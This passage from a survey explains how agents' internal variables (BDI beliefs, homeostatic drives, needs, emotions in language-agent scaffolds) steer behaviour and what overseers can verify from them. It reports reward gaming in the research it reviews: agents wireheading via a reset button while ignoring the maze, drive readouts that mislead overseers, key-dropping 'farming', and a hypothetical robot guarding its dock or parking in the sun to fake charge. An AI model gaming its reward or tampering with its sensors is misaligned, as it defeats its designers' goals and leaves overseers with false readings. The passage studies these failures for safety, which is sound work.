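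A robot also receives information from a world that nobody can model completely. Fisher, Dennis and Webster avoid modelling it by giving the agent every combination of beliefs that its sensors could produce. For example, Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent with four on-off inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating, and whether the driver is braking. That makes 16 combinations each time new information can arrive, including some in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once, which a faulty sensor could report.

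The checker Agent Java PathFinder runs the agent's own code rather than a simplified copy, which could omit a mistake in the original. Running the full code makes the checker slow.

### Satellites, aircraft and convoys

The rule that Fisher, Dennis and Webster most want an agent to obey is:

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends", and ◊ means "at some future moment". If the agent believes doing φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. For example, a robot that believes continuing would cause a collision never intends to continue.

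Dennis and colleagues checked more specific properties on a group of satellites that fly in formation. One concerns the messages a follower sends to its leader. With shortened names, it reads:

□(A report(in position) ⇒ B assigned(middle) ∧ B holding(middle))

The follower satellite never reports that it is in position unless it believes that the middle is its assigned place and that it is holding that place. The checker confirmed this over 472 states in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Someone who relies on the reports therefore knows that they match the satellite's beliefs, but the satellite could still be wrong about where it is.

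The search grew quickly once thrusters could fail:

| What the checker confirmed, if planning succeeds | Thrusters that can break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, if its manoeuvres also succeed | None | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if repairs also succeed | One | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

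The properties differ between rows, so the rows don't isolate the effect of scale. A modern computer would be faster than the laptop used, but that would only postpone the problem, because each additional on-off belief can double the number of combinations.

Model checking found real faults in the satellite program that earlier tests had missed. The team had already tested the program on physical models and in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures. Model checking then exposed further cases, such as a thruster that reported a fault again after the agent had repaired it, and the programmers added plans to deal with them. In another case, a satellite that received new orders during a repair could try to move to two places at once. These faults are probably the best practical argument for the method, because they depended on unusual timing that a tester would be unlikely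 to try.

A proof covers only the formula, however, not the English sentence next to it. Dennis and colleagues report that the leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions. The formula they print only rules out one satellite having the left, middle and right positions at once, so a satellite could still have both the left and the middle. This may be a misprint, but an overseer who read just the English would not notice it.

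Writing a rule formally can also reveal problems in it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster report checks of an unmanned aircraft against parts of Britain's Rules of the Air. One rule requires aircraft to turn right when they meet head-on, and another requires them to make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. Taken literally, the two conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. The formal version of the second rule applies only when the agent believes it is turning as part of navigation.

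This checker cannot handle larger systems. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) studied vehicles that join and leave a motorway convoy. They proved that a vehicle never starts changing lane to join if it never believes the leader has agreed. Verifying a single agent took about 12 hours, and checking the whole convoy this way was infeasible. They therefore built a simplified model of a leader and three followers by hand, with timings, and a different checker verified its properties in under 3 seconds. They also tested the agent's code against formulas drawn from the simplified model, because the quick result is of little use if the two behave differently. When they added procedures for communication delays to the agent, the original checker could no longer verify anything.

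### The Common Model of Cognition

Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, want to bring such checks to Soar and ACT-R. The Common Model describes the parts these architectures share, such as working memory, long-term memory and a central controller that applies rules. The team built three toy agents in both architectures: one that eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, one that recalls which person was in which place, and one that solves the jug puzzle. They translated the agents by hand into state machines for the model checker nuXmv. They meant to check that each agent completes its task and eventually halts.

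The paper reports no proved properties because the team did not run the checker. Its findings are about translation. Soar's operators fitted a state machine well, while ACT-R's parallel buffers and its choice of rules by utility needed more simplification. Translating was tedious and error-prone, and the team plans a compiler to automate it. The paper cites earlier projects that did run automatic checks, including one by Langenfeld and colleagues that searched ACT-R models for deadlocks and faulty rules.

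The translation leaves out learned utilities, activation, random variation in retrieval, and Soar's learning of new rules. The ACT-R version of the first agent eats before it drinks only because the eating rule has a higher utility. A proof about a state machine that fixes this order would not apply to an agent whose utilities had changed with experience. The halting check would have been informative for the jug agent, since the team says its ACT-R version may loop.

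### Rules for changes of emotion

Brännström and Nieves (2026) apply similar methods to emotional variables in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*. They represent an emotion as a combination of appraisals, as in the 2009 version of Soar, and include an appraisal of how much control the person has. Their language adds a rule of the form "g forbids to cause f", meaning that if g holds now, f must not hold at the next step, whatever action is taken in between. A program then generates only the sequences of actions that obey every such rule.

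This lets a designer forbid a change from one emotional state to another, even if both states are acceptable in themselves. The states are the system's model of a human user's emotions, not the agent's own. A designer could write the same kind of rule for an agent's mood score, for instance to stop it from going from calm to panic in one step. For a human user, the guarantee depends on how accurately the system estimates what the person feels.

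### False beliefs and learned components

The proofs about BDI agents have a similar limit. Dennis and colleagues proved that their cruise-control agent accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. If a programmer renamed "safe" to G1073 throughout, as McDermott might suggest, the checker would prove the same theorem about G1073. The proof therefore shows that the variable influences the agent's behavior, since the agent will not order the car to accelerate if an overseer sets "safe" to false and keeps it there. The variable's accuracy remains unproved, because it depends on the sensors and on a separate formula for safe distances.

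In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) proved a property of an agent's beliefs, which does not guarantee what the robot physically does. Their wheeled robot inspects a mock nuclear waste store using ordinary, unverified navigation software. A small BDI agent monitors the laser scanner and overrides that software if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. The safety requirement was that the robot must then stop immediately, but the property they proved is that if the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

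The property uses "eventually" in place of "immediately" because the checker cannot handle deadlines, so an agent that stopped an hour later would also pass. The property would hold even if the brakes failed, because the agent's only plan sends the stop signal and then adds the belief "stopped" itself. The test code printed in the paper supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the full test was the same, the check never covered the situation the property is about, though with such a short plan the property very probably holds anyway.

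A separate proof and laboratory tests give better evidence that the robot stops. Benjumea and colleagues proved, for a model of the program that relays commands to the wheels, that a stop request replaces every command with zero speed. When they moved obstacles into the robot's path in the laboratory, it stopped every time. They add that stopping is not always safe, since the robot might stop beside a hazard.

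Their design also partly addresses the problem of learned components, because nobody has to prove anything about a neural network that steers the robot if a verified agent can reliably stop it. But this works only for dangers that engineers can define explicitly, such as getting too close to an obstacle. In the prototype, both systems use the same laser scanner, so a single fault could give them both false readings. The team plans to use separate sensors in the final version.

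Another option is to state the assumptions about the world and prove what follows from them. Dennis and colleagues proved that a rescue robot on a grid of nine squares will find a trapped person if its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption. Because real sensors are sometimes wrong, *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) translates agent programs for PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities.

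Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that an agent's beliefs may be wrong, but argue that it is still useful to separate errors of choice from errors of belief. They call an agent "innocent" if it caused harm because its beliefs were not accurate enough, rather than knowingly. They point out that aircraft safety arguments usually assume that a well-informed pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas engineers can check this for an agent. After an accident, a proof about the agent's choices would let investigators concentrate on its sensors, the code that turns readings into beliefs, and the machinery that carries out its orders. With the delivery robot that stopped on a crossing, investigators would soon find the outdated battery table.

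Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design that would make such an investigation easier. A BDI agent makes the main decisions, neural networks do only narrow jobs such as recognising images, and all information passes through or is copied to one central component. If an operator asked why a rover had gone to waypoint C instead of B, the agent could answer that it believed there was an obstacle on the way to B, and show the camera image for her to check. If an inspector asked why the rover can't go somewhere, the agent would try out the instruction internally and report which rule blocked it. They had not yet built the system.

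The separation is less helpful when the agent has no belief about the danger. The delivery robot that cuts across a playground has no variable for children. If its designers rebuilt it as a BDI agent with the same gap, it would never believe that the shortcut could lead to harm, so it would satisfy B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ on every trip. Its sensors could be working and its choices could follow from its beliefs, so investigators would have to ask why the designers had left children out.

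## How do drive variables direct robots and reinforcement learners?

In a BDI agent, a programmer writes the goals and the plans for reaching them. Designers of drive-based agents often instead choose a few internal quantities for the agent to regulate, such as its charge or temperature, and give each one a set point, the value it should stay close to. The drive is a number that measures how far the agent is from its set points. Agents that learn get a reward whenever the drive falls, and find out by trial and error which actions lower it. Some researchers call such systems interoceptive AI, after interoception, an animal's sense of the state of its own body.

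An overseer can read and change the set points, but she usually can't read the policy in the same way, because the agent learned it and stores it in a neural network.

### From Hull's drives to a reward

The psychologist Clark Hull published his drive-reduction theory in 1943. In this theory, a bodily need produces a drive, and an animal learns to repeat whatever reduces that drive. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but critics found cases it didn't fit. Animals eat before they are short of food. People work for money, which meets no bodily need by itself. Animals don't find food rewarding when an experimenter puts it straight into a vein, even though it meets the need.

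Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, answered these objections by combining Hull's idea with reinforcement learning. They describe the internal state H as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set point h*. The drive is the distance between the levels and the set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

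The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The designer chooses n and m. When both are 2, D is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The 2014 paper mistakenly gives 1 as the value of both for this case, but a later review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), gives the correct value.

Suppose a robot has to maintain its charge and coolant, each with a set point of 10. It starts with a charge of 6 and a coolant level of 7, so it is 4 short on charge and 3 short on coolant, and D = √(16 + 9) = 5.

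| Action | Levels before | Levels after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to charge | (6, 7) | (9, 7) | 3.16 | 1.84 |
| Add 3 more to charge | (9, 7) | (12, 7) | 3.61 | −0.44 |
| Add 3 to coolant instead | (9, 7) | (9, 10) | 1.00 | 2.16 |

The robot loses reward when it adds charge a second time, because the level overshoots the set point. At (10, 10), any change in charge or coolant loses reward, so the robot has nothing left to gain. A robot that earned a point for every unit of charge would never reach such a state. In practice the robot doesn't stay at (10, 10), because charge and coolant run down and it has to replenish them.

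Changing a set point changes what the robot should do. If the overseer lowers the coolant set point to 7 while the robot is at (9, 7), the drive drops to 1 at once. Adding 3 units of coolant would then raise the drive to 3.16, so the robot would receive a reward of −2.16 for that action instead of the 2.16 shown in the table.

The value of charging also depends on the coolant. With coolant at 7, raising the charge from 6 to 9 earns 1.84, but with coolant at 10 the same increase earns 3. Keramati and Gutkin see this as a strength, since a hungry animal is less interested in other rewards. But an inspector can't tell from the charge reading alone how much the robot stands to gain from charging. She also has to know the formula, because if n and m are both 1, the drive at (6, 7) is 7 and the same increase in charge earns 3 whatever the coolant level.

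### When seeking reward keeps an agent stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that a policy which collects the most reward also keeps the drive lowest, provided that the agent discounts the future. Discounting means that the agent multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1, for every step it has to wait. Their proof takes a few lines. If the drive goes from D₀ to D₁ to D₂ and so on until it reaches 0, the total discounted reward is

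(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives:

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The sum in the last bracket is the total discounted drive. D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, so a larger reward means a smaller total drive.

The robot at (6, 7) can reach its set points by adding 3 units of charge, 3 of coolant and a last unit of charge, or it can start with the coolant. With γ = 0.9, the two orders come out like this:

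| Order | Drive at each step | Total discounted drive | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge first | 5, 3.16, 1, 0 | 4.06 | 4.59 |
| Coolant first | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 4.90 | 4.51 |

Dealing with the larger shortage first is better by both measures. Without discounting (γ = 1), each order earns exactly 5. A route on which the robot first overheated until its drive was 50 would also earn 5, because the robot would earn back every point it had lost as its drive fell again. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent that doesn't discount rewards could risk its own survival.

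The proof also compares only paths that end at the set point. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) removed that condition in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* by counting the agent's whole future in continuous time, assuming its internal levels stay within some bounds.

The most important condition for an overseer is that the agent estimates the effects of its actions without bias. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by taste before they have digested it, which would explain why food delivered into a vein isn't rewarding and why saccharin is, even though it has no calories. They model over-eating by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for very tasty food. They show that, when there is only one need and the drive is the squared distance from its set point, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point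 by T/2K, where K is how much the food raises the level.

The same could happen in a robot. Suppose that charging adds 3 units at a time and that an engineer has added a bonus of 6 for each visit to the dock, perhaps to speed up training. The set point in memory is still 10, but the rewards are identical to those of a robot with a set point of 11. They are also identical to those of a robot with a set point of 10 and a gauge that reads one unit low. An inspector who saw the robot overcharging could not tell from its behaviour whether the fault was in the bonus, the set point or the gauge.

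### Acting before there is a need

An agent that learns can act on a need before it arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a signal and then alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the signal came. When the experimenters left out the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response, because a small rise in temperature beforehand prevented a larger drop later.

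Yoshida and colleagues describe a related case in which an agent has to move one variable away from its set point so that another can return to its own. For example, the immune system raises body temperature to fight an infection. A policy that minimises the drive over the long run may therefore raise it temporarily. An overseer who sees the drive going up can't conclude that the agent is malfunctioning or has stopped trying to meet the need. She would have to know what the agent expects to happen next, which the drive variable doesn't show.

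### Needs and urges in Psi and MicroPsi

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed Psi, a theory of how needs, thinking and emotion interact, and Joscha Bach based the agent program MicroPsi on it. Their agents need energy and an undamaged body, as well as affiliation (acceptance by others), certainty (being able to predict what will happen) and competence (succeeding at what they attempt). Each need has a level that falls over time, like the water in a leaky tank, and an urge signals how far that level is below its target. In MicroPsi, a weight determines how much each need counts against the others.

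The agent considers both how strong each urge is and how likely it is to satisfy it. In a simplified version, it multiplies each urge by its weight and by the estimated probability of success, then acts on the highest score. Suppose that both weights are 1, the urge for energy is 0.6 with a 50 per cent chance of finding any, and the urge for certainty is 0.5 with an 80 per cent chance of satisfying it by exploring. The scores are 0.30 and 0.40, so the agent explores even though its urge for energy is stronger. If a designer doubles the weight on energy, that score rises to 0.60 and the agent looks for food.

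A person can make an agent more sociable or more cautious by changing one weight. The estimated chance of success is harder to adjust because it comes from the agent's experience. As that estimate changes, the agent's priorities could shift even if the designer's weights stayed the same for months.

Some needs are also harder to check for accuracy than others. An engineer can compare an energy level with a meter, but there is no meter for competence, which the program calculates from its own record of successes and failures. An agent that attempted only easy tasks would therefore have the maximum competence level.

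### How persistent state stops dithering

An agent with several needs may switch between them too often. If it is slightly more hungry than thirsty, a mouthful of food makes thirst the greater need, so it walks to the water, takes a sip, and walks back. Bryson (2008), in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, calls this dithering and argues that agents need state that lasts longer than a reaction but not as long as a memory. She writes that in animals, the brain's electrical activity selects actions within tens of milliseconds, while hormones influence behaviour for minutes or longer. She thinks most AI systems have neglected this longer-lasting influence.

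Bryson's solution gives each drive a level, two thresholds and a latch, which is a single true-or-false value. The level rises with time and falls when the agent acts to satisfy the need. For example, an agent might start eating when its hunger reaches 80 and stop when it drops to 20. Between the thresholds, the latch records whether the agent has already started eating. Psi similarly gives the motive currently controlling behavior a bonus that another motive must overcome to replace it.

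An inspector therefore has to check the latch as well as the hunger level. An agent that started eating at a hunger of 80 keeps eating as its hunger falls through 50, but one that stopped at 20 is doing something else when its hunger climbs back to 50. If she tests the agent by setting its hunger to 50, the result depends on the latch, and she might wrongly conclude that hunger has no influence.

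Latches can also make an agent too persistent. Bryson used them in simulated monkeys that alternated between grooming each other and wandering about. A monkey whose partner left just before it was satisfied might spend five minutes looking for another partner, then need only five more seconds of grooming. She therefore tried flexible latching, which let the agents reconsider their priorities after an interruption. She compared the methods by measuring how much time the agents had left for low-priority activities after meeting their basic needs. Latching always left more time than dithering, but strict latching lost much of its advantage when interruptions were common, and flexible latching largely restored it.

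Designers use the drive levels in this system mainly to make the agent change activity at intervals, well before it is in danger, so Bryson warns against mistaking them for signals of true starvation. An observer who sees a hunger of 90 can infer that the agent will soon look for food, but not that it is about to run out of energy. The rest of the agent is easy to follow, because programmers write the plans that each drive triggers. The small wheeled robot R5 also runs on drives with handwritten plans.

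### What the learning agents did

Agents that learn how to meet their needs have no such plans. Keramati and Gutkin tested the simplest possible case, an agent with a single need, whose level it could raise or lower by one unit at a time. The set point was 0. They started 100,000 copies at a level of 30 and ran them for 1,500 steps. The average level moved to the set point, and no copy ever got further than 61 from it. But the agents had no information about where danger began, so a machine that breaks at 50 could still break.

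Laurencon and colleagues put an agent in a closed area with several resources hidden at fixed places. Its internal levels kept falling whether it acted or not. It also got tired. Above one level of fatigue it could not run, and above a higher level it could not walk. The designers gave the agent its drive function at the start, and it had to learn everything else. It used one neural network to predict how its body and surroundings would change and another to predict its total future drive.

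To see what the agent had learned, they set the second network's inputs to show that the agent had none of one resource and the right amount of everything else, then recorded the network's prediction at every point in the area. The predicted drive was lower near the missing resource. An inspector could use the same method on other agents, because named inputs let her test a network's predictions under specific conditions even if she can't read the network itself. The resulting map shows where the network predicts the agent would be better off, but not how the agent would get there or what it would do on the way.

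*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) reported a simpler experiment in more detail. The agent needed two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, and started with very little of either. At first, both levels fell below zero, which a real animal would not have survived. By 6,000 steps the agent was beginning to hold the first resource near its set point, and by 8,000 it was approaching the second. By 14,000 its performance had levelled off and it walked straight from one supply to the other. About 30 per cent of its actions were random throughout, to keep it exploring.

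The experiment shows that the method can work in a small, predictable world with one agent and two needs, but it did not compare the method with any other type of learner. Both papers warn that learning may become difficult with many internal variables.

In the 2024 version, fatigue was separate from the drive, and the agent stopped when fatigue crossed its threshold. If the agent stopped halfway to a resource with both levels low and the drive high, an observer could not tell why from the drive alone.

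### What a drive reveals about a learned policy

Suppose the university retrains its delivery robot, and rewards it for keeping its battery near 80 per cent as well as for delivering parcels. The overseer knows which variable the robot is trained to keep steady, but not whether it will do so by going to its own dock, driving more slowly, refusing uphill deliveries, or pushing another robot off a charger. All of these reduce the drive, and for a given change in charge the reduction is the same whichever method the robot uses.

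Yoshida and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage because designers don't have to specify a separate reward for each behaviour. Simulated agents have learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to move to reach food. Researchers have since applied the method to agents that see through cameras and to a physical robot. But the more behaviour an agent works out for itself, the less its designers can predict from the list of needs.

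Changing a set point may not redirect an agent that has finished learning. The continuous learners receive the difference between each level and its set point as an input, so a new set point changes that input immediately, and the agent will probably respond sensibly if it has met similar differences before. But if a network receives only the raw battery level, moving the set point changes the reward and none of the inputs, so the robot behaves as before until further training changes its policy. The feeling variable in the 2009 version of Soar similarly affected behaviour only through learning.

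Designers can recover some of the lost detail by giving each need its own learner. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single network with a set of smaller learners, one for each variable, which all suggest actions to a common decision process. The study was about performance, and the modular agent did better. It should also be easier to audit. If the charging module gave the shortcut across the playground a high score and the coolant module gave it a low one, an inspector would know which need was responsible, but not why that module's network scored the route highly.

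### The safety argument for goals that can be satisfied

Many worries about advanced AI concern agents that can always gain by getting more of something. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that bounded goals leave an agent with less to gain from optimising further, which weakens its incentive to take extreme actions. If too much food is as bad as too little, an agent has no reason to take all of it. Having several needs should also help, since an agent can't make up for a lack of water by eating.

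Pihlakas built small grid worlds to test whether agents behave in this way. In one, an agent loses points when it has eaten too little or too much. Another adds a need for water, and a third adds gold coins, which the agent can collect without limit but should not pursue at the expense of food and drink. In another, food grows back only if the agent leaves some of it. An agent that only maximises what it eats will fail in most of these worlds.

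The argument is sound but limited. In the table above, a robot at (6, 7) can never gain more than 5 points by meeting its needs, so it has less to gain from a dangerous plan than a robot that collects charge without limit. But capping the gain doesn't limit what the robot will do to secure it. A robot that wants to be certain of staying at 80 per cent tomorrow might guard the dock all night, which on a busy campus could be as disruptive as hoarding batteries. The set point also covers only what the designers listed. Delivering parcels is a separate goal, and if the robot earns a point for each one, that reward has no upper limit.

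Pihlakas also says that these worlds should prevent specification gaming, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designers intended, because the agent has to balance several goals with diminishing returns. Experiments with similar rewards in other grid worlds suggest that this protection doesn't extend to those worlds.

### Acting on the sensor

The delivery robot could also reduce its drive by changing the battery reading without charging the battery. For example, it might learn to park in the sun, because a warm battery often gives a higher voltage. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent interferes with its own reward in this way. A bounded reward might seem likely to discourage wireheading, because the agent has so little to gain.

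*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this on agents in two small mazes. In the first, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each ran from 0 (satisfied) to 1 and grew with time. The drive was the sum of their squares. The agent's reward was the fall in drive plus up to 1 for reaching the goal. All three needs started at 0.5, so the drive started at 0.75 and no policy could earn more than that from its needs in one attempt.

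Metoyer then turned an unused action into a button that reset all the needs to zero. The agent learned to solve the maze in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In the second maze, which has a similar puzzle, it succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it.

The agents ignored the maze even though the incentives favoured reaching the goal. In the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and then going to the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They weren't skilled at tampering either, since their choices were close to random, and when the needs grew slowly they pressed the button less often than random choices would have. Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that even random behaviour hits the button often enough to collect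 nearly all of the 0.75, and that these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

A readout of the needs would have misled an overseer here, because the need to open doors no longer accurately recorded whether the agent had opened any. The trained agents' average drive was between 0.02 and 0.04, so all three needs looked almost perfectly satisfied throughout, although the agents opened the door in only about one attempt in six.

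The readout would have been much more useful for detecting another fault. When the needs grew quickly, many agents in the first maze learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly, because each pick-up relieved one need. Metoyer calls this farming. In these agents, the need to pick things up stayed low while the other two needs were close to their maximum, so anyone looking at the three numbers could have seen that something was wrong. In the second maze, farming appeared early in training and then nearly always disappeared.

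The needs helped as long as the agent couldn't reset them. With only the goal reward, 11 of 20 runs solved the first maze. Adding the needs raised this to 20 of 20, but then adding the reset button lowered it to 1 of 20. Most of the benefit probably came from rewarding the agent for useful steps such as picking up the key, because agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly.

Charging the agent for each press solved the problem:

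| Price per press | Runs that solved the maze | Share of steps spent on the button (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer wrongly predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low. All the runs used one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings, and a version that explored differently might not have failed. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that an agent will leave its sensors alone just because it has little to gain by touching them.

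The penalty was also easy to set because the designer had built the button and knew which action to penalize. But if a delivery robot had learned to park in the sun, its engineers would have to notice this before they could change the reading. The battery variable wouldn't help them notice, because it would show a healthy charge.

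## How do language-model agents store mood, needs and goals outside the model?

A designer can give a language-model agent a hunger level with a few lines of code and no training. The scaffold stores the number in a file or a database. In the read step, it turns the number into words, such as "John is very hungry", and adds them to the prompt. In the write step, ordinary code or another call to the model calculates the new number from what the agent just did. The model stores nothing between calls, so a number the scaffold leaves out of the prompt can't affect what the model writes.

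An overseer can open the file and change a value such as hunger, which is much easier than finding hunger in a network's activations. But the scaffold often relies on a language model both to update the value and to act on it. The model may update it incorrectly, or the sentence in the prompt that states it may have little effect on the model's behavior.

### Generative Agents and CoALA

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues published Generative Agents, a simulated town whose characters ran on a language model. Each character planned its day in plain English, carried out the plan, and revised it after observing something relevant. The scaffold recorded each character's experiences in a memory stream and retrieved some of them for later prompts. Characters also reflected on their memories and stored the conclusions.

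A person could read all of this, but no variable held a character's mood or hunger. An inspector had to infer from the memories whether a character was angry. The model had to do the same, and sometimes failed. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "emotional amnesia". A character who has been insulted may be no more irritable in later conversations than before.

Sumers and colleagues proposed CoALA, a framework that describes language agents in the vocabulary of Soar and ACT-R. It sorts an agent's memory into modules and sets out the actions the agent can take. The vocabulary is useful, but in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that language agents did not inherit the restrictions that Soar and ACT-R enforce. In those architectures, an agent's rules cannot directly change its utilities.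 In a typical language agent, "procedural memory" may just be the name of a text file, and nothing stops a lesson about how to do a task from overwriting a fact, or an expired permission from allowing an action.

### Humanoid Agents

In *Humanoid Agents*, Wang, Chiu and Chiu (2023) added named variables to Generative Agents and tested both the write step and the read step. Each character has five needs (fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy). Each need is scored from 0 (unmet) to 10 (fully met), with energy starting at 10 and the others at 5. The character also has one of seven emotions, normally "neutral", and a closeness score for every other character. The system ran on ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than today's models.

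The agent acts every 15 simulated minutes. When a need falls to 3 or below, the scaffold describes it with an adjective. For fullness, 3 becomes "slightly hungry", 2 "hungry", 1 "very hungry" and 0 "extremely hungry". The model reads this phrase with the rest of the day's plan and decides whether to change the plan. A character who is very hungry three hours before dinner might have a snack.

The scaffold includes a need in the planning prompt only when its value is 3 or below. If an overseer lowers fun from 9 to 4, the prompt stays the same, but lowering it from 4 to 3 adds the words "slightly bored". The graph on the system's dashboard would show the first change as much larger.

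After each activity, the scaffold prompts the model with a yes-or-no question about each need, for example whether the activity involved "eating food". A yes adds one point to the need, and a no gives it a fixed chance of losing one. To check these answers, three volunteers labelled the 144 activities of two characters over one simulated day, using the same instructions as the model.

The model agreed with the volunteers' majority on 97 per cent of activities for fullness and 86 per cent for energy. It did much worse on the other three needs:

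| Need | Model said yes | Volunteers said yes | Model agreed with volunteers | Agreement from always saying no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 34% | 4.9% | 69% | 95% |
| Fun | 44.4% | 10.4% | 66% | 90% |
| Social contact | 47.2% | 24.3% | 74% | 76% |

The last column follows from the volunteers' answers. A program that always answered no would have matched those answers better than the model did on all three needs, but it would have been useless as a write step because the scores could never rise.

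The errors were understandable. One of the two characters, John Lin, runs a pharmacy, and the model counted giving medicine to customers as improving his own health. It also counted routine work as fun, and activities as social when nobody else was clearly present. The designers expected health to fall by one point every five hours, or fewer than four points in an 18-hour day. The model's answers would instead add about 24 points per character over the same day. The score would soon reach the top of the scale, and John's dashboard would show excellent health because he had given medicine to customers.

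Wang and colleagues tested the read step by starting characters with one need at zero and measuring how much of the day they spent on activities that satisfied it. They compared this with a normal day for eight characters, including several from the television series *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*:

| Need set to zero | Time spent on it on a normal day | Average change | Range across characters |
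|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 2.75 hours | +156% | +53% to +240% |
| Energy | 5.75 hours | +56% | −39% to +153% |
| Fullness | 2.75 hours | +35% | −45% to +112% |
| Social contact | 8.75 hours | +12% | −15% to +34% |
| Fun | 11 hours | −9% | −26% to +12% |

Health clearly had an influence, since every character spent more time on it. The other results are less consistent. Rachel Greene spent 45 per cent less time eating on the day she woke up extremely hungry, and two characters did not change their eating time at all. The percentages also exaggerate some differences, since a 35 per cent rise in eating and a 12 per cent rise in socialising both amount to roughly an extra hour.

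Wang and colleagues suggest that fun had no positive effect because characters already spent most of a normal day enjoying themselves, so the boredom soon wore off. The faulty write step probably contributed. If the model counts ordinary work as fun, a few hours at the till will lift the score above 3, and the prompt will stop mentioning boredom. The model probably also decided which activities counted as fun when the researchers measured the outcome, since the measured 11 hours is much closer to the model's estimates than to the volunteers'. If so, the write step's errors also affected the results of the read test.

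Emotions changed even faster than needs. A character who woke up sad could be neutral after washing, so Wang and colleagues switched off the write step to hold each emotion fixed for the whole day. Out of 72 activities, angry characters then performed an average of 15 more that expressed anger, such as going for a run to let it out. Sadness and fear each added 10, disgust 4 and surprise 1, while happiness slightly reduced the number of happy activities. In normal operation, an emotion set by an overseer, such as "sad", might last only 15 minutes.

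Closeness had little effect on tone. Between 89 and 100 per cent of characters' remarks were positive, whether the scaffold described the characters as distant or very close. An overseer could therefore set the closeness score accurately and still fail to make two characters sound cold towards each other.

### Emotion linked to memory

Sentipolis (2026) replaces the single emotion word with three numbers: pleasure, arousal (how energised the character feels) and dominance (how much in control it feels). Each runs from −1 to 1. The scaffold updates them quickly during a conversation and more slowly when the character reflects on its past. They also fade towards zero:

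s(t + Δt) = s(t) × 2^(−Δt/T)

T is the half-life, which Fu and colleagues set at 120 minutes. If an argument at noon lowers a character's pleasure to −0.8 and nothing else affects it, pleasure will be −0.4 at two o'clock and −0.2 at four.

The scaffold puts a written description of the emotion in the model's prompt instead of these numbers. To produce it, the scaffold finds the nearest points in a set of human emotion data, takes an emotion label from them, and has a model write a vivid paragraph based on the label, the character's profile and relevant memories. Fu and colleagues chose this method because models respond better to emotion described in words, but it makes the numbers harder to use as a control, because different sets of values can produce the same label and the paragraph written from that label can vary widely.

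A character's memories can also affect its replies independently of its current emotion values. The scaffold stores each memory with a record of how the event affected the character, and includes summaries of these emotional memories in later prompts. Suppose an overseer resets an angry character to zero on all three scales. When the character next meets the person it argued with, the scaffold may retrieve the argument and its emotional record, and the model may write an angry reply despite the neutral values. To calm the character reliably, the overseer would have to edit its memories too.

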